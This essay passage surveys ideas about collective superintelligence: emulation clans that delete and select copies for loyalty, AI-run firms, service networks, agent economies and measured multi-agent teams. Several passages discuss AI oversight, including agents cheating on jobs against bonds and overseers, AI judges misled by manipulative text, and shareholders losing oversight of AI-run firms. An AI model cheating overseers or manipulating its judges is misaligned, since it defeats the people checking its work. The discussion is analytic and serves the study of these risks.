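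The first advantage is productivity. People work much better at some moments than others, and they do no work while asleep. A superorganism could save a mind's state regularly and pick the one from when the mind worked best. For each short job, it would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, a copy would first learn the background, and the superorganism would then save that copy's state and start new copies from it for the remaining pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

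The group could also use deletion to experiment with education. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that did best and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way. Most of the altered minds would probably be impaired or mentally ill, so this research would be practical only if the group was willing to delete them.

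The group could produce loyal workers in a similar way. Before using a saved mind widely, it could give copies of that mind psychological tests, observe them in staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Every new copy starts with the motives of the mind that passed the tests. If the copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, its experiences have little time to change those motives.

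Shulman gave several reasons why a mind might consent. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. To them, replacing an em with a copy made the night before might seem no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman noted, the survey covered only successors, not a sibling copy that carries on living. Other minds might accept deletion as soldiers accept death for their country.

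Minds like these need not be common at first. People will keep copying an em as long as it earns more than its hardware costs to rent, which will push wages down to the level of the rent. Then a lineage that is even slightly more productive can outbid the others for hardware. A country could forbid this copying, but it might then fall behind a country that allowed it.

War could have the same effect. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike and each certain to lose 90% of its population in retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace everything it lost with new hardware and saved copies, so it would be more willing to attack.

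A superorganism might also be better at keeping the peace. Shulman proposed that mutually distrustful superorganisms could enforce a treaty using joint inspection teams with copies from each side. The inspectors could look at everything but send only short, public messages, in which it would be hard to hide codes. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home.

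With enough agreements of this kind, many superorganisms could form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single highest decision-maker. Shulman thought this would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition, in which clans adopt any change that raises output even if it risks insanity or a change of values. But it would raise the danger that bad values take over permanently. The same saved mind could staff a liberal state's police force or a totalitarian one's. The argument does not depend on emulating human brains. Shulman made it for intelligent programs in general in a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

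### Would the copies stay loyal?

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the evidence points to smaller groups. Successful species and organisations share values strongly on small scales, such as within a brain or a team, and much less across a species or a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may adapt too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

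The comparison with nations is not conclusive, because nations cannot reset their citizens to an earlier state, as a clan can with its copies. But a copy that is reset after a few hours cannot learn anything that takes longer. Saving a new state after a period of learning preserves what the copy learned, along with any change in its values, and every later copy then inherits both. The copies would still agree with each other, but perhaps no longer with the mind that the builders tested. The builders could repeat the tests on each new state, but the more often the clan learned something, the more testing they would have to do.

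Hanson's point about innovation is harder to answer. Ems that adapt to different jobs may change in ways that nobody can combine in one mind, and the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A clan can therefore keep one version and innovate slowly, or keep many versions and accept that they will diverge.

Shared origin is not enough to make copies loyal to each other. Two copies of a selfish person have the same values but opposed interests, because each wants to be the one who survives. A superorganism needs members who care more about the group's aims than about themselves. Hanson argued that evolution and culture have been adapting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time, so adapting them much further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

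Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman described. An em could agree before copying that each copy would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Getting ems that accept such a deal takes much less selection than getting ems that are completely devoted. But Hanson conceded that workers copied from one highly trained em would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

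He is probably right about ordinary business. Shulman's case is stronger where no court can enforce a contract, such as between rival states, or where thieves can copy a clan's most valuable minds faster than the law can stop them. A clan held together by contracts would be a federation of minds, and only Shulman's version would be coherent in the sense of having one set of goals.

### A firm run by copies of its chief executive

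In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs descended from today's language models. He gave a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

The essay uses Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as its example. No human can closely oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which could plan every product and review every change to the code. A much larger AI at the centre, "mega-Sundar", would keep producing smaller, specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. Patel thinks that spending $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar could be worthwhile, since one good strategic decision might earn billions. A successful firm could also copy itself, which human firms can't do because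 their skill and culture depend on people who can't be copied.

A principal-agent problem arises when employees pursue their own aims instead of their employer's. Patel expects this problem to vanish inside the automated firm. He adds in a footnote that it would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing while the AIs running the firm knew everything. The same worry applies to I. J. Good's linked machines. If all the managers are copies of one mind with the wrong goal, no colleague is likely to object.

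The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way of avoiding the costs of dealing through the market, so easier coordination inside firms should make them larger. Patel nevertheless doubts that one firm must absorb the whole economy. He argues, following the writer Gwern Branwen, that internal plans can drift from reality and that firms need profits and losses in an outside market to correct them.

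Merging is the weakest part of the scheme. Averaging the copies' weights, as in distributed training, would probably fail, because a copy that has spent a year designing chips and one that has spent it negotiating contracts will have very different weights. Patel expects mega-Sundar to use better methods, such as written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations and edits to particular weights, leaving "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In another footnote, he suggests that a narrower channel might be better, because it forces the sender to compress a thought into something useful.

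Even with perfect communication, mega-Sundar would have a lot to take in. If each of a million copies sent it one page a day, it would have to read about 12 pages a second. It could split the reading among many copies of itself, but then something would have to combine their summaries.

### How fast a hierarchy can combine information

Roy Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and worked out which networks of them are most efficient. Their task is to reduce N items to one result, for example by adding up sales or picking the best of N projects. A processor needs one step to read an item and combine it with what it already has. Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, spells out the model's assumptions that processors make no errors and that messages take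 no time to travel. Reading a message still takes one step, like reading any other item.

In the fastest arrangement, all P processors start on the raw data at once, with N/P items each. Then they pair off. One of each pair passes its result to the other, which combines the two in a single step, and this halves the number of processors still at work. The halving continues until one result remains. If P is a power of 2 and divides N exactly, the total is

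steps = N/P + log₂ P

The organisation chart looks odd, because the top manager handles raw data like everyone else and has one direct subordinate at every lower level. It is still faster than a balanced pyramid and needs fewer processors. With 32 processors, it takes 32 + 5 = 37 steps to handle 1,024 items. A balanced pyramid in which every manager has two subordinates would need 63 processors and take 42 steps, by the formulas in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003).

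Suppose, for illustration, that each message takes 100 steps to travel. If a step lasts a nanosecond, this is the time light takes to cover 30 metres. Each level then takes 101 steps instead of one, and the total becomes N/P + 101 log₂ P.

| Processors | Steps with instant messages | Steps with a 100-step delay at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 513 | 613 |
| 4 | 258 | 458 |
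| 8 | 131 | 431 |
| 16 | 68 | 468 |
| 32 | 37 | 537 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1,011 |

Adding processors helps across almost the whole range of team sizes when messages are instant. With the delay, the fastest team has only eight processors, and a team of 1,024 is barely faster than a single processor.

The table applies only to this way of pairing off, so it doesn't show that spread-out organisations have to be small. Pairing off takes long because it needs many slow messages in a row. In a flat team, 32 processors could handle 32 items each and report directly to a 33rd. With a message delay of 100 steps, this would take 32 + 100 + 32 = 164 steps. Thirty-two subordinates remain the best number for a flat team at any delay up to 960 steps, when a single processor would be just as fast.

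Fast local links help further. If 32 sites have 16 processors each, with slow links only between sites, each site can combine its 32 items in 6 steps. The results then take 100 steps to reach one of the sites, and the processors there combine them in another 6. The total of 112 steps is close to the minimum for any computation that has to use a slow link. This is a small example of the workshop's rule for Dyson Minds, "map locally, reduce rarely".

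The builder could also run the top manager of the flat team ten times as fast as the others. It could then take reports from 128 subordinates with 8 items each, and the job would take about 121 steps without extra levels or local networks. This is a better argument for giving mega-Sundar a lot of computing power than the value of its decisions alone. However, the top manager would have to be faster at serial work, which extra hardware doesn't always provide.

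These figures are for work that processors can do in pieces and in any order, such as adding or finding a maximum. A discussion has to happen in order, because each reply depends on the previous message. Ten messages back and forth over the slow link would take 1,000 steps in transit, about as long as one processor needs for the whole sum.

### Stale information at the centre

Conditions may change before a large organisation has combined its information. Timothy Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) models a head office that divides a resource among many shops whose costs keep changing. The model's processors share memory freely, so any benefit of delegation comes from faster calculation.

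If the head office divides the resource among all 1,024 shops itself, it uses information that is 14 periods old. If it instead divides the resource among 32 divisions, and each division divides its share among 32 shops, the divisions use information that is only 9 periods old, for about 4% more computation. If 90% of any unusual cost persists from one period to the next, information from 14 periods ago predicts 23% of an unusual cost, while information from 9 periods ago predicts 39%. The head office's own decisions get worse, however, because they now use information that is 18 periods old.

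Van Zandt found that a firm has an ideal size when its managers have to be paid, and that this size shrinks if conditions change faster. If managers cost nothing, the firm can grow without limit, but the head office's decisions become less and less valuable as it grows. Copied managers would be cheap, so an automated firm might well become enormous. Its size would then make it harder for everything in the firm to flow "from a single coherent vision", as Patel hopes it will.

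Copying successful small firms does not avoid the delay either. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, point out that a large firm made of divisions that behave exactly like small firms is just several small firms. To act as one firm, it has to combine their forecasts, which takes time. This delay does not always make large firms less efficient, though. A large firm can use fresh information about some parts of its business and older information about the rest, and what it learns in one market may help it predict another. Whether these advantages outweigh the delay depends on how closely the markets are related and how quickly they change.

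### When every worker makes the same mistake

Radner's processors never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner studied processors that do, where the task is to pick the best of N options by comparing two at a time. In each comparison, the manager has a fixed probability of discarding the better option, and mistakes are independent.

For 1,024 options and a 1% error rate, the formula gives a single manager only about a 10% chance of finding the best option, because that option has to survive hundreds of comparisons on average. Radner's hierarchy of 32 finds it 81% of the time, since no option faces more than 36 comparisons. The flat team of 33, which is faster over slow links, finds it 72% of the time.

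Copies of the same mind are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If a flaw in the original makes it underrate a certain kind of option, every copy will underrate it too, and arranging the copies in a hierarchy will not correct the error. Shared flaws also make checking less effective. A majority vote among three managers with independent 1% error rates would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, but three identical copies that looked at the same evidence in the same way would all vote alike and still be wrong 1% of the time. Anyone who discovers how to deceive the original mind can also deceive every copy.

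A firm could give its copies different training or evidence, or hire from other clans, as ems in Hanson's world do when they form teams. Each of these makes the workers' mistakes less alike by making the workers less alike, but Shulman's case for trusting them depends on their being the same.

### Knowledge hierarchies and AI

Hierarchies can also divide up knowledge. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Luis Garicano (2000) showed that when it is hard to find out who knows the answer to a problem, it makes sense for ordinary workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions to specialists, who then spend no time on routine work.

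Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to a model of this kind. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, and each job comes with a problem of random difficulty on the same scale. People solve the problems that are easier than their level of knowledge, so z is also the share that they can solve alone. A worker who is stuck can ask a "solver", which uses up a fraction h of the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support

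n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is one half, a human solver could support about 13 AI workers that solve 85% of their problems, or 200 that solve 99%.

The AI agents in the model all have the same fixed knowledge and run on rented computing power, which is plentiful compared with human time. Firms have at most two layers. Ide and Talamàs found five possible kinds of firm: humans working alone, AIs working alone, humans supervising humans, humans supervising AIs, and AIs advising humans. No firm has AI in both layers, because an AI in the top layer would know only what the AI workers below it already knew. If each AI can solve 85% of problems, 13 workers with one AI above them would complete about 11 jobs, while all 14 working separately would complete about 12.

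So in this economy, a firm in which copies of one executive manage other copies would be pointless. Patel could answer that his copies would specialise and that mega-Sundar would have far more time to think. Both replies mean that the managers would no longer be identical to the workers.

Output is higher when AI can both work independently and give advice than when it can only advise, but the most knowledgeable people gain the most. The least knowledgeable people can lose if the independent AI is no better than an ordinary worker, and they gain if it is good enough to be a solver. AI that can only advise helps them more than independent AI does in either case.

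Ide and Talamàs keep the AI's knowledge below 1 in their main model, which they say rules out superintelligence. At exactly 1, the outcome changes abruptly, and the most knowledgeable humans are certain to lose. Even then, the AI would only have reached the top of a scale that humans already cover. A billion copies would solve more problems than one copy, but not harder problems.

A group can do better if its members know different things. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the theory to problems that need two kinds of knowledge, and notes that the human and AI in its model could equally well be two types of AI. Suppose that one AI can handle 90% of the engineering in a set of problems and 50% of the law, that the other has the opposite strengths, and that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Each can solve 45% of the problems alone. If both try every problem separately, they solve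 65% between them. If they can combine their knowledge on the same problem, they solve 81%.

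## Networks of specialised AI services and markets of agents

Two AIs with different specialities can solve more problems together than any number of copies of either one. A superintelligence might therefore consist entirely of specialists, with no single mind in charge. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligent ability is more likely to arrive in this form than as one all-purpose agent.

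### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler's basic unit is a service, which takes a request, performs a task of limited scope and returns a result. His main example is translation. A superintelligent translator might have extensive knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, because this helps it translate accurately. But each job is to turn one text into another, and training for both quality and efficiency would penalise computation spent on anything else. Drexler concludes that stronger optimisation narrows what such a system does, however broad its knowledge.

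Developers build larger services out of smaller ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken directions combines vision, planning, speech recognition and language understanding. In a network with millions of services, something has to match each task to a suitable one. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and training the system so that each service lies close to the tasks it does well. If a and b are vectors of length 1, a common measure of closeness is

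similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

In two dimensions, a request at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a service at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against one at (0.8, −0.6). Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the online retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products.

If no existing service is close enough, the request goes to a slower and more expensive system that trains a new one. Automated research systems support this process and can look for new network designs and training methods. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering the space of possible tasks, and he sees general intelligence as the service network's ability to keep filling the gaps. Matching requests to services is easier than splitting a large job into the right pieces and noticing when the results don't fit together.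 Drexler assigns these harder tasks to further services that coordinate the rest.

He also places Good's intelligence explosion in the process of AI research rather than in an individual machine. This research consists of tasks such as proposing, tuning and testing designs. Services can take over these tasks one by one, and each improvement speeds up later work. The resulting products can stay fixed until their developers replace them. Central training also lets products share experience. If a million cars send their data to one training centre, the next version learns from a million times as much driving as a single car has done, and each car bears a millionth of the training cost.

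### Would a single agent win?

The main objection is that a unified agent would outcompete the network. It could consider a whole problem at once, apply lessons from one field to another and act without waiting for anyone to define the next task. Its owner could tell it to make money, a goal that is hard to express as a list of bounded tasks. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions.

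Drexler replies that an agent able to improve itself would need the skills of an AI researcher, and developers who had automated those skills could use them to build services directly. He doubts that merging everything into one agent would simplify the work. Running a chemical company takes knowledge of chemistry, finance and customer relations, which have little to do with each other, so the same divisions would reappear inside the agent, where they would be harder to inspect. He also argues that human guidance need not slow progress, because basic research needs little of it and finding out what people want is part of developing applications.

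This last argument works well for designing a spacecraft, where building the wrong design quickly has no benefit. It works less well for financial trading or cyberattacks, where a rival that skips human approval may win by a few seconds. Drexler adds that a comprehensive set of services would, by definition, include anything a general agent could do. This definition covers capability but not cost, and a single model trained on everything may be cheaper than thousands of specialised ones.

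Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, and he calls agents with open-ended goals, such as maximising money, a particularly difficult problem. But he claims that superintelligent services could come first and help to control them.

### How well the systems of 2025–2026 fit

Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Large language models now do much of this, as a single model can translate a novel, write a program and discuss organic chemistry. The components have therefore turned out far more general than he expected.

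The way people use general models fits Drexler's picture better. Most requests are bounded, and a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates demand for software that sends each task to a suitable model. Standard protocols make services easier to combine. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange requests. The result is a network of services, often provided by general models. It also contains agents that work towards a goal over many steps, which Drexler allowed for as long as their tasks were bounded.

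### An economy of agents

Services with different owners need a way to pay each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a market whose members include personal assistants, research agents and robots. For example, if two assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation, one can give it up in exchange for virtual currency from the other, then spend that currency on something its user cares about more. Using a separate currency would partly insulate the ordinary economy from problems in the agent market.

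Payment for a larger job would pass back along the chain of agents that contributed to it. If one agent hires a second, which hires a third, each would receive credit for what it contributed to the work of the agent that hired it. These contributions are difficult to work out. Suppose four agents produce a report worth $100, and the report would be worthless without any one of them. If an agent's contribution is the value that would be lost without it, each contributed $100, but there is only $100 to share. The proposal calls for credit based on usefulness but gives no formula for dividing it.

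For shared resources such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets don't guarantee that an auction passes this test, because a more capable agent may bid better. Early studies have found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

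Disputes would go through three levels. Automated overseers would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or transaction while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide novel, complex or high-stakes cases. The "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms are thought to have caused a sudden market collapse, is the example of what could go wrong. The proposal recommends small trials, such as managing a university's electricity grid, but includes no formal model or simulation of the whole economy.

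### General intelligence from limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, considers whether such a network could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do any task that humans routinely do, before any single agent could. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first asks the second to find company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to analyse trends, and then writes the summary itself.

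A network of specialised agents with a central coordinator is less general than it looks, because the coordinator needs broad knowledge of its own. To produce a financial report, for example, it has to know what the report requires, which agents to ask and whether their answers make sense. An agent that could do this for every kind of task would already be most of the way to general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might also work without a central coordinator if agents find and buy each other's skills. The judgement then has to come from the market's rules or from many separate agents.

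The hypothesis also depends on individual agents remaining limited. In late 2025 its proponents noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, which weakens this reason for expecting general ability to appear first in groups of agents. Their cost argument still holds, because a cheap specialist may be the better choice even when a more general model could do the job.

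Payment in this scheme depends on smart contracts, programs that release money automatically when a task meets agreed conditions. Because a simple program can't assess a complex report, an AI judge would decide whether it passed. Agents would deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. In an emergency, automatic circuit breakers could slow or stop trading. To detect an emerging patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They give no threshold for these signs, so the hypothesis doesn't yet specify when a group of agents would count as a patchwork AGI.

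### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer a more sweeping version in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and not from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the accounting system could do things that he could not. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city, not a single meta-mind".

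In the essay, an agent with a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy a different part of the work and combines the results. Any copy can do the same with its part, and the groups dissolve when the problem is solved. Institutions built around fixed roles handle disagreements. A court, for example, needs a judge, lawyers and a jury, and it works the same way whoever fills those roles. Government AIs and company AIs would audit each other. The essay contains no payment scheme or formal model.

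Its main evidence comes from single models. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. The models began doing this when training rewarded them only for accuracy, and experiments that encouraged the debates indicated that they contribute to the models' success. But all the points of view in such a debate come from one set of weights. The finding supports including several perspectives, but one large model can evidently do that without outside agents.

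The historical argument has a similar gap. People could not enlarge their brains, so they had to organise to become more capable. Developers can both enlarge a model and connect it to others, and history doesn't show which will work better.

Evans and colleagues also see an early glimpse of agent society in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls the site's posts a "uniquely messy corpus". It also warns that the apparent AI agents connected with a popular paper on another site, clawxiv, could be people pretending to be AIs.

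### When to buy and when to build

Coase's theory of why firms exist also implies when a firm should use the market instead. A buyer in a market has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and make sure that the supplier keeps to it. Giving instructions inside a firm avoids some of this but requires management. A firm should therefore buy a service from outside when

outside price + cost of dealing < cost of doing it internally + cost of managing it

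Agents can make this comparison for every small task. Tomašev and colleagues describe COALESCE, a system that lets an agent split up its work, compare the cost of doing each part itself with the cost of outsourcing it, and hire specialists where that is worthwhile. The table shows a made-up example in dollars.

| | Do it internally | Hire, slow negotiation | Hire, fast negotiation | Hire, fast negotiation, hard to check |
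|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Searching and bargaining | 0 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Managing or checking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 8.01 | 12.01 |

Fast negotiation favours hiring outside agents over doing the work within a firm, unless the result is hard to check. But machine speed also makes firms easier to manage, so it can enlarge firms as well as markets. Tomašev and colleagues note that a coordinating AI could in principle communicate with every member of a group directly, and that members copied from one model may be less likely to have conflicting aims.

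Verification remains expensive because even fast answers have to be checked for errors. Bonds help only if cheating is likely to be detected. Suppose an agent can gain $50 by doing a job badly and the overseer catches 5% of such cases. If a caught agent keeps the $50, the bond has to exceed $1,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest work, an honest agent with a $1,000 bond loses an average of $10 per job. An AI judge can reduce the cost of checking, but it may miss the same errors as the agents it judges or be misled by text designed to manipulate it. Checking each agent also does not assure the safety of the whole system, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out, because agents that are safe separately may do harm in combination.

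Liability also remains hard to assign. A harmful purchase might result from a faulty model, bad data, a malicious request, an attack by another agent or an unforeseen interaction. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes linking every agent, including those created by other agents, to a legal owner. It also suggests treating a coordinated group as one responsible entity, as the law treats a corporation. But a group that dissolves after ten seconds has no assets to pay compensation, so someone has to put up the money in advance.

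Competition can discourage safety checks, which take time and computing power. Careful agents may lose business to careless ones if buyers can't tell them apart. Reliable certificates would help buyers choose. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating with each other. Faster trading gives them more chances to learn this and leaves people less time to notice.

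Markets suit work that a buyer can test easily, such as a program with a good set of tests or a proof that a computer can check. Long-term strategy, where a mistake may take years to show, is better kept within one organisation and given to agents whose record is known.

### Coordination without direct messages

Agents can also coordinate without negotiating, by changing a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it without needing to know which others are using it, and the trail fades once the food has gone.

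*Liquid brains, solid brains* (2019), by Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest, distinguishes solid brains from liquid ones. A solid brain has lasting connections between fixed parts, like the neurons in a human head. In a liquid brain, the parts move about or keep changing partners, as they do in ant colonies and immune systems. In software, a market in which agents continually find new partners is more liquid than a fixed sequence of services.

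Movement can be part of how a group of agents computes. In a simulation described in *What is a liquid brain?* (2019), agents had to agree on the correct one of two states, with each agent copying the majority of its neighbours. Agents that stayed still got stuck in patches of local agreement. Moving agents could reach the correct answer, and they did so sooner when their paths took them further and mixed the groups more. Liquid brains also store information differently from neural networks. *Statistical physics of liquid brains* (Piñero and Solé, 2019) found that a liquid brain's stable states can depend on how many members are in each condition, whereas a neural network's depend on the strength of its connections.

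Researchers have modelled insect colonies in more detail than any of the proposed agent economies. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) describes algorithms for how insects search for food, choose a new nest, divide up work and estimate how crowded an area is. It reports simulations of the algorithms and proofs of some of their properties, and the results generally agree with biologists' observations. *Foraging Ants as Liquid Brains* used the measured movements of ants in a model that reproduced how efficiently they find food. A colony can do all these tasks with approximate answers and after losing a few members.

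The method is much less suited to tasks that depend on exact relationships. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) explains that brains learn by strengthening links between particular neurons, which is hard to imagine among anonymous insects that keep moving. Even searching benefits less than one might expect, because searchers that wander randomly from the same starting point keep covering the same ground. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, argues that swarms and brains need not differ in what they can compute in principle, but that brains are far faster and scale much better in practice. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that it is still an open question which problems liquid brains solve better.

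A network of AI agents could combine the two forms, since each agent is a solid brain even when the network is liquid. Unlike anonymous ants, agents with lasting identities and reputations could learn which partners to trust. They could coordinate through a shared database, as ants do through scent trails, but they might fill it with repetitive or false information. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging a fee that rises with the proportion of a new entry that repeats existing data, so adding an entry that was 95% redundant would be expensive. The fee wouldn't stop an attacker from adding false information, so the database would also need a filter for malicious text.

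### When does a network count as one mind?

The functional answer depends on what a group does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements, has goals and acts on them consistently. The group's judgements can differ from its members'. Suppose three AIs will accept a contract only if it is both profitable and legal.

| | Profitable? | Legal? | Accept? |
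|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | yes | yes | yes |
| Second AI | yes | no | no |
| Third AI | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

One majority believes that the contract is profitable and another that it is legal, but a majority votes to reject it. If the group has to be consistent, it could vote only on the two conditions and accept the contract when both pass. It would then accept a contract that two of its three members oppose, for reasons that the group holds as a whole. On the functional view, a network that reliably works like this has a mind of its own in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do.

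A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that there is a mind. The members and the voting rule fully explain the result, so the "group's belief" may be just a convenient summary. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to imitate a brain, and doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything. The same doubt applies to a market of AI agents, and no record of what the market does would settle it.

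The ability to hold a conversation, which Bostrom thought the scientific community lacked, doesn't settle whether a system is a single mind. Drexler's network could include a service that presents all the others through one interface, so that users would seem to be talking to one mind even if the services belonged to rival owners and had no common goal.

The functional answer is enough for the narrower question of whether a network is a coherent mind, with parts that act as one agent. The network has to solve problems that no member could solve, and it has to keep to its decisions even when some of its parts would gain by breaking them. The first condition is not enough because a market can meet it while its members work against each other. An open market of agents would usually fail the second, while a set of services under one owner could pass. Drexler warns that there is no sharp line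 between the two, and that a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

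## Teams of AI agents that have been built and measured

Developers now use the term "AI agent" for a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a web browser, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. Several agents can work as a team by sending each other text. These teams are far from superintelligent, but researchers can measure them, unlike a clan of emulations or a future agent economy.

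### Five structures on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk to each other.

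The experiment covered 260 combinations of structure, task and model. The strongest of its nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every structure had the same tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing than an agent working alone. The table gives the single agent's average success rates and the relative change for two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
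|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Averaged over all tasks and structures, working in a team lowered performance by 0.3%. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

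The contrast between finance and Minecraft comes from how well the work divides. In finance, one agent can study a company's regulatory news while another reads its filings and a third looks at its operations. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then moves the materials, then crafts the wall. In the centralised teams, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Kim and colleagues scored the two tasks as almost equally complex, so complexity doesn't explain the difference.

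The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be multiples of the failure rate, because the single agent already failed about half the tasks, and that rate could only roughly double. The teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent.

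A coordinator did reduce some kinds of mistake. In 24% of cases, agents in independent teams lost track of something already established, compared with 8% in centralised teams. But the independent teams were a poor test of what independent agents can do, because they had no vote and the program that joined their answers did not compare them.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task. This rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software and command-line tests.

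The statistics behind the threshold are weaker than this suggests. The threshold is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the average effect of adding agents, can't be distinguished from zero. That coefficient's 95% range alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.7 above it. The baseline result that survived the paper's strictest check was a different one, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

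*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on customer service. A single agent was a better choice than a team at every capability level measured, and it cost far less. Customers reveal what they know one turn at a time, so nobody can divide the job among agents in advance. The comparison may have been unfair to the team, because its planner did not receive the tool descriptions.

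### How much of the gain is extra computing?

Kim and colleagues held computing fixed, but developers often build teams to use more of it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends out several subagents at once. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90% on an internal test. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

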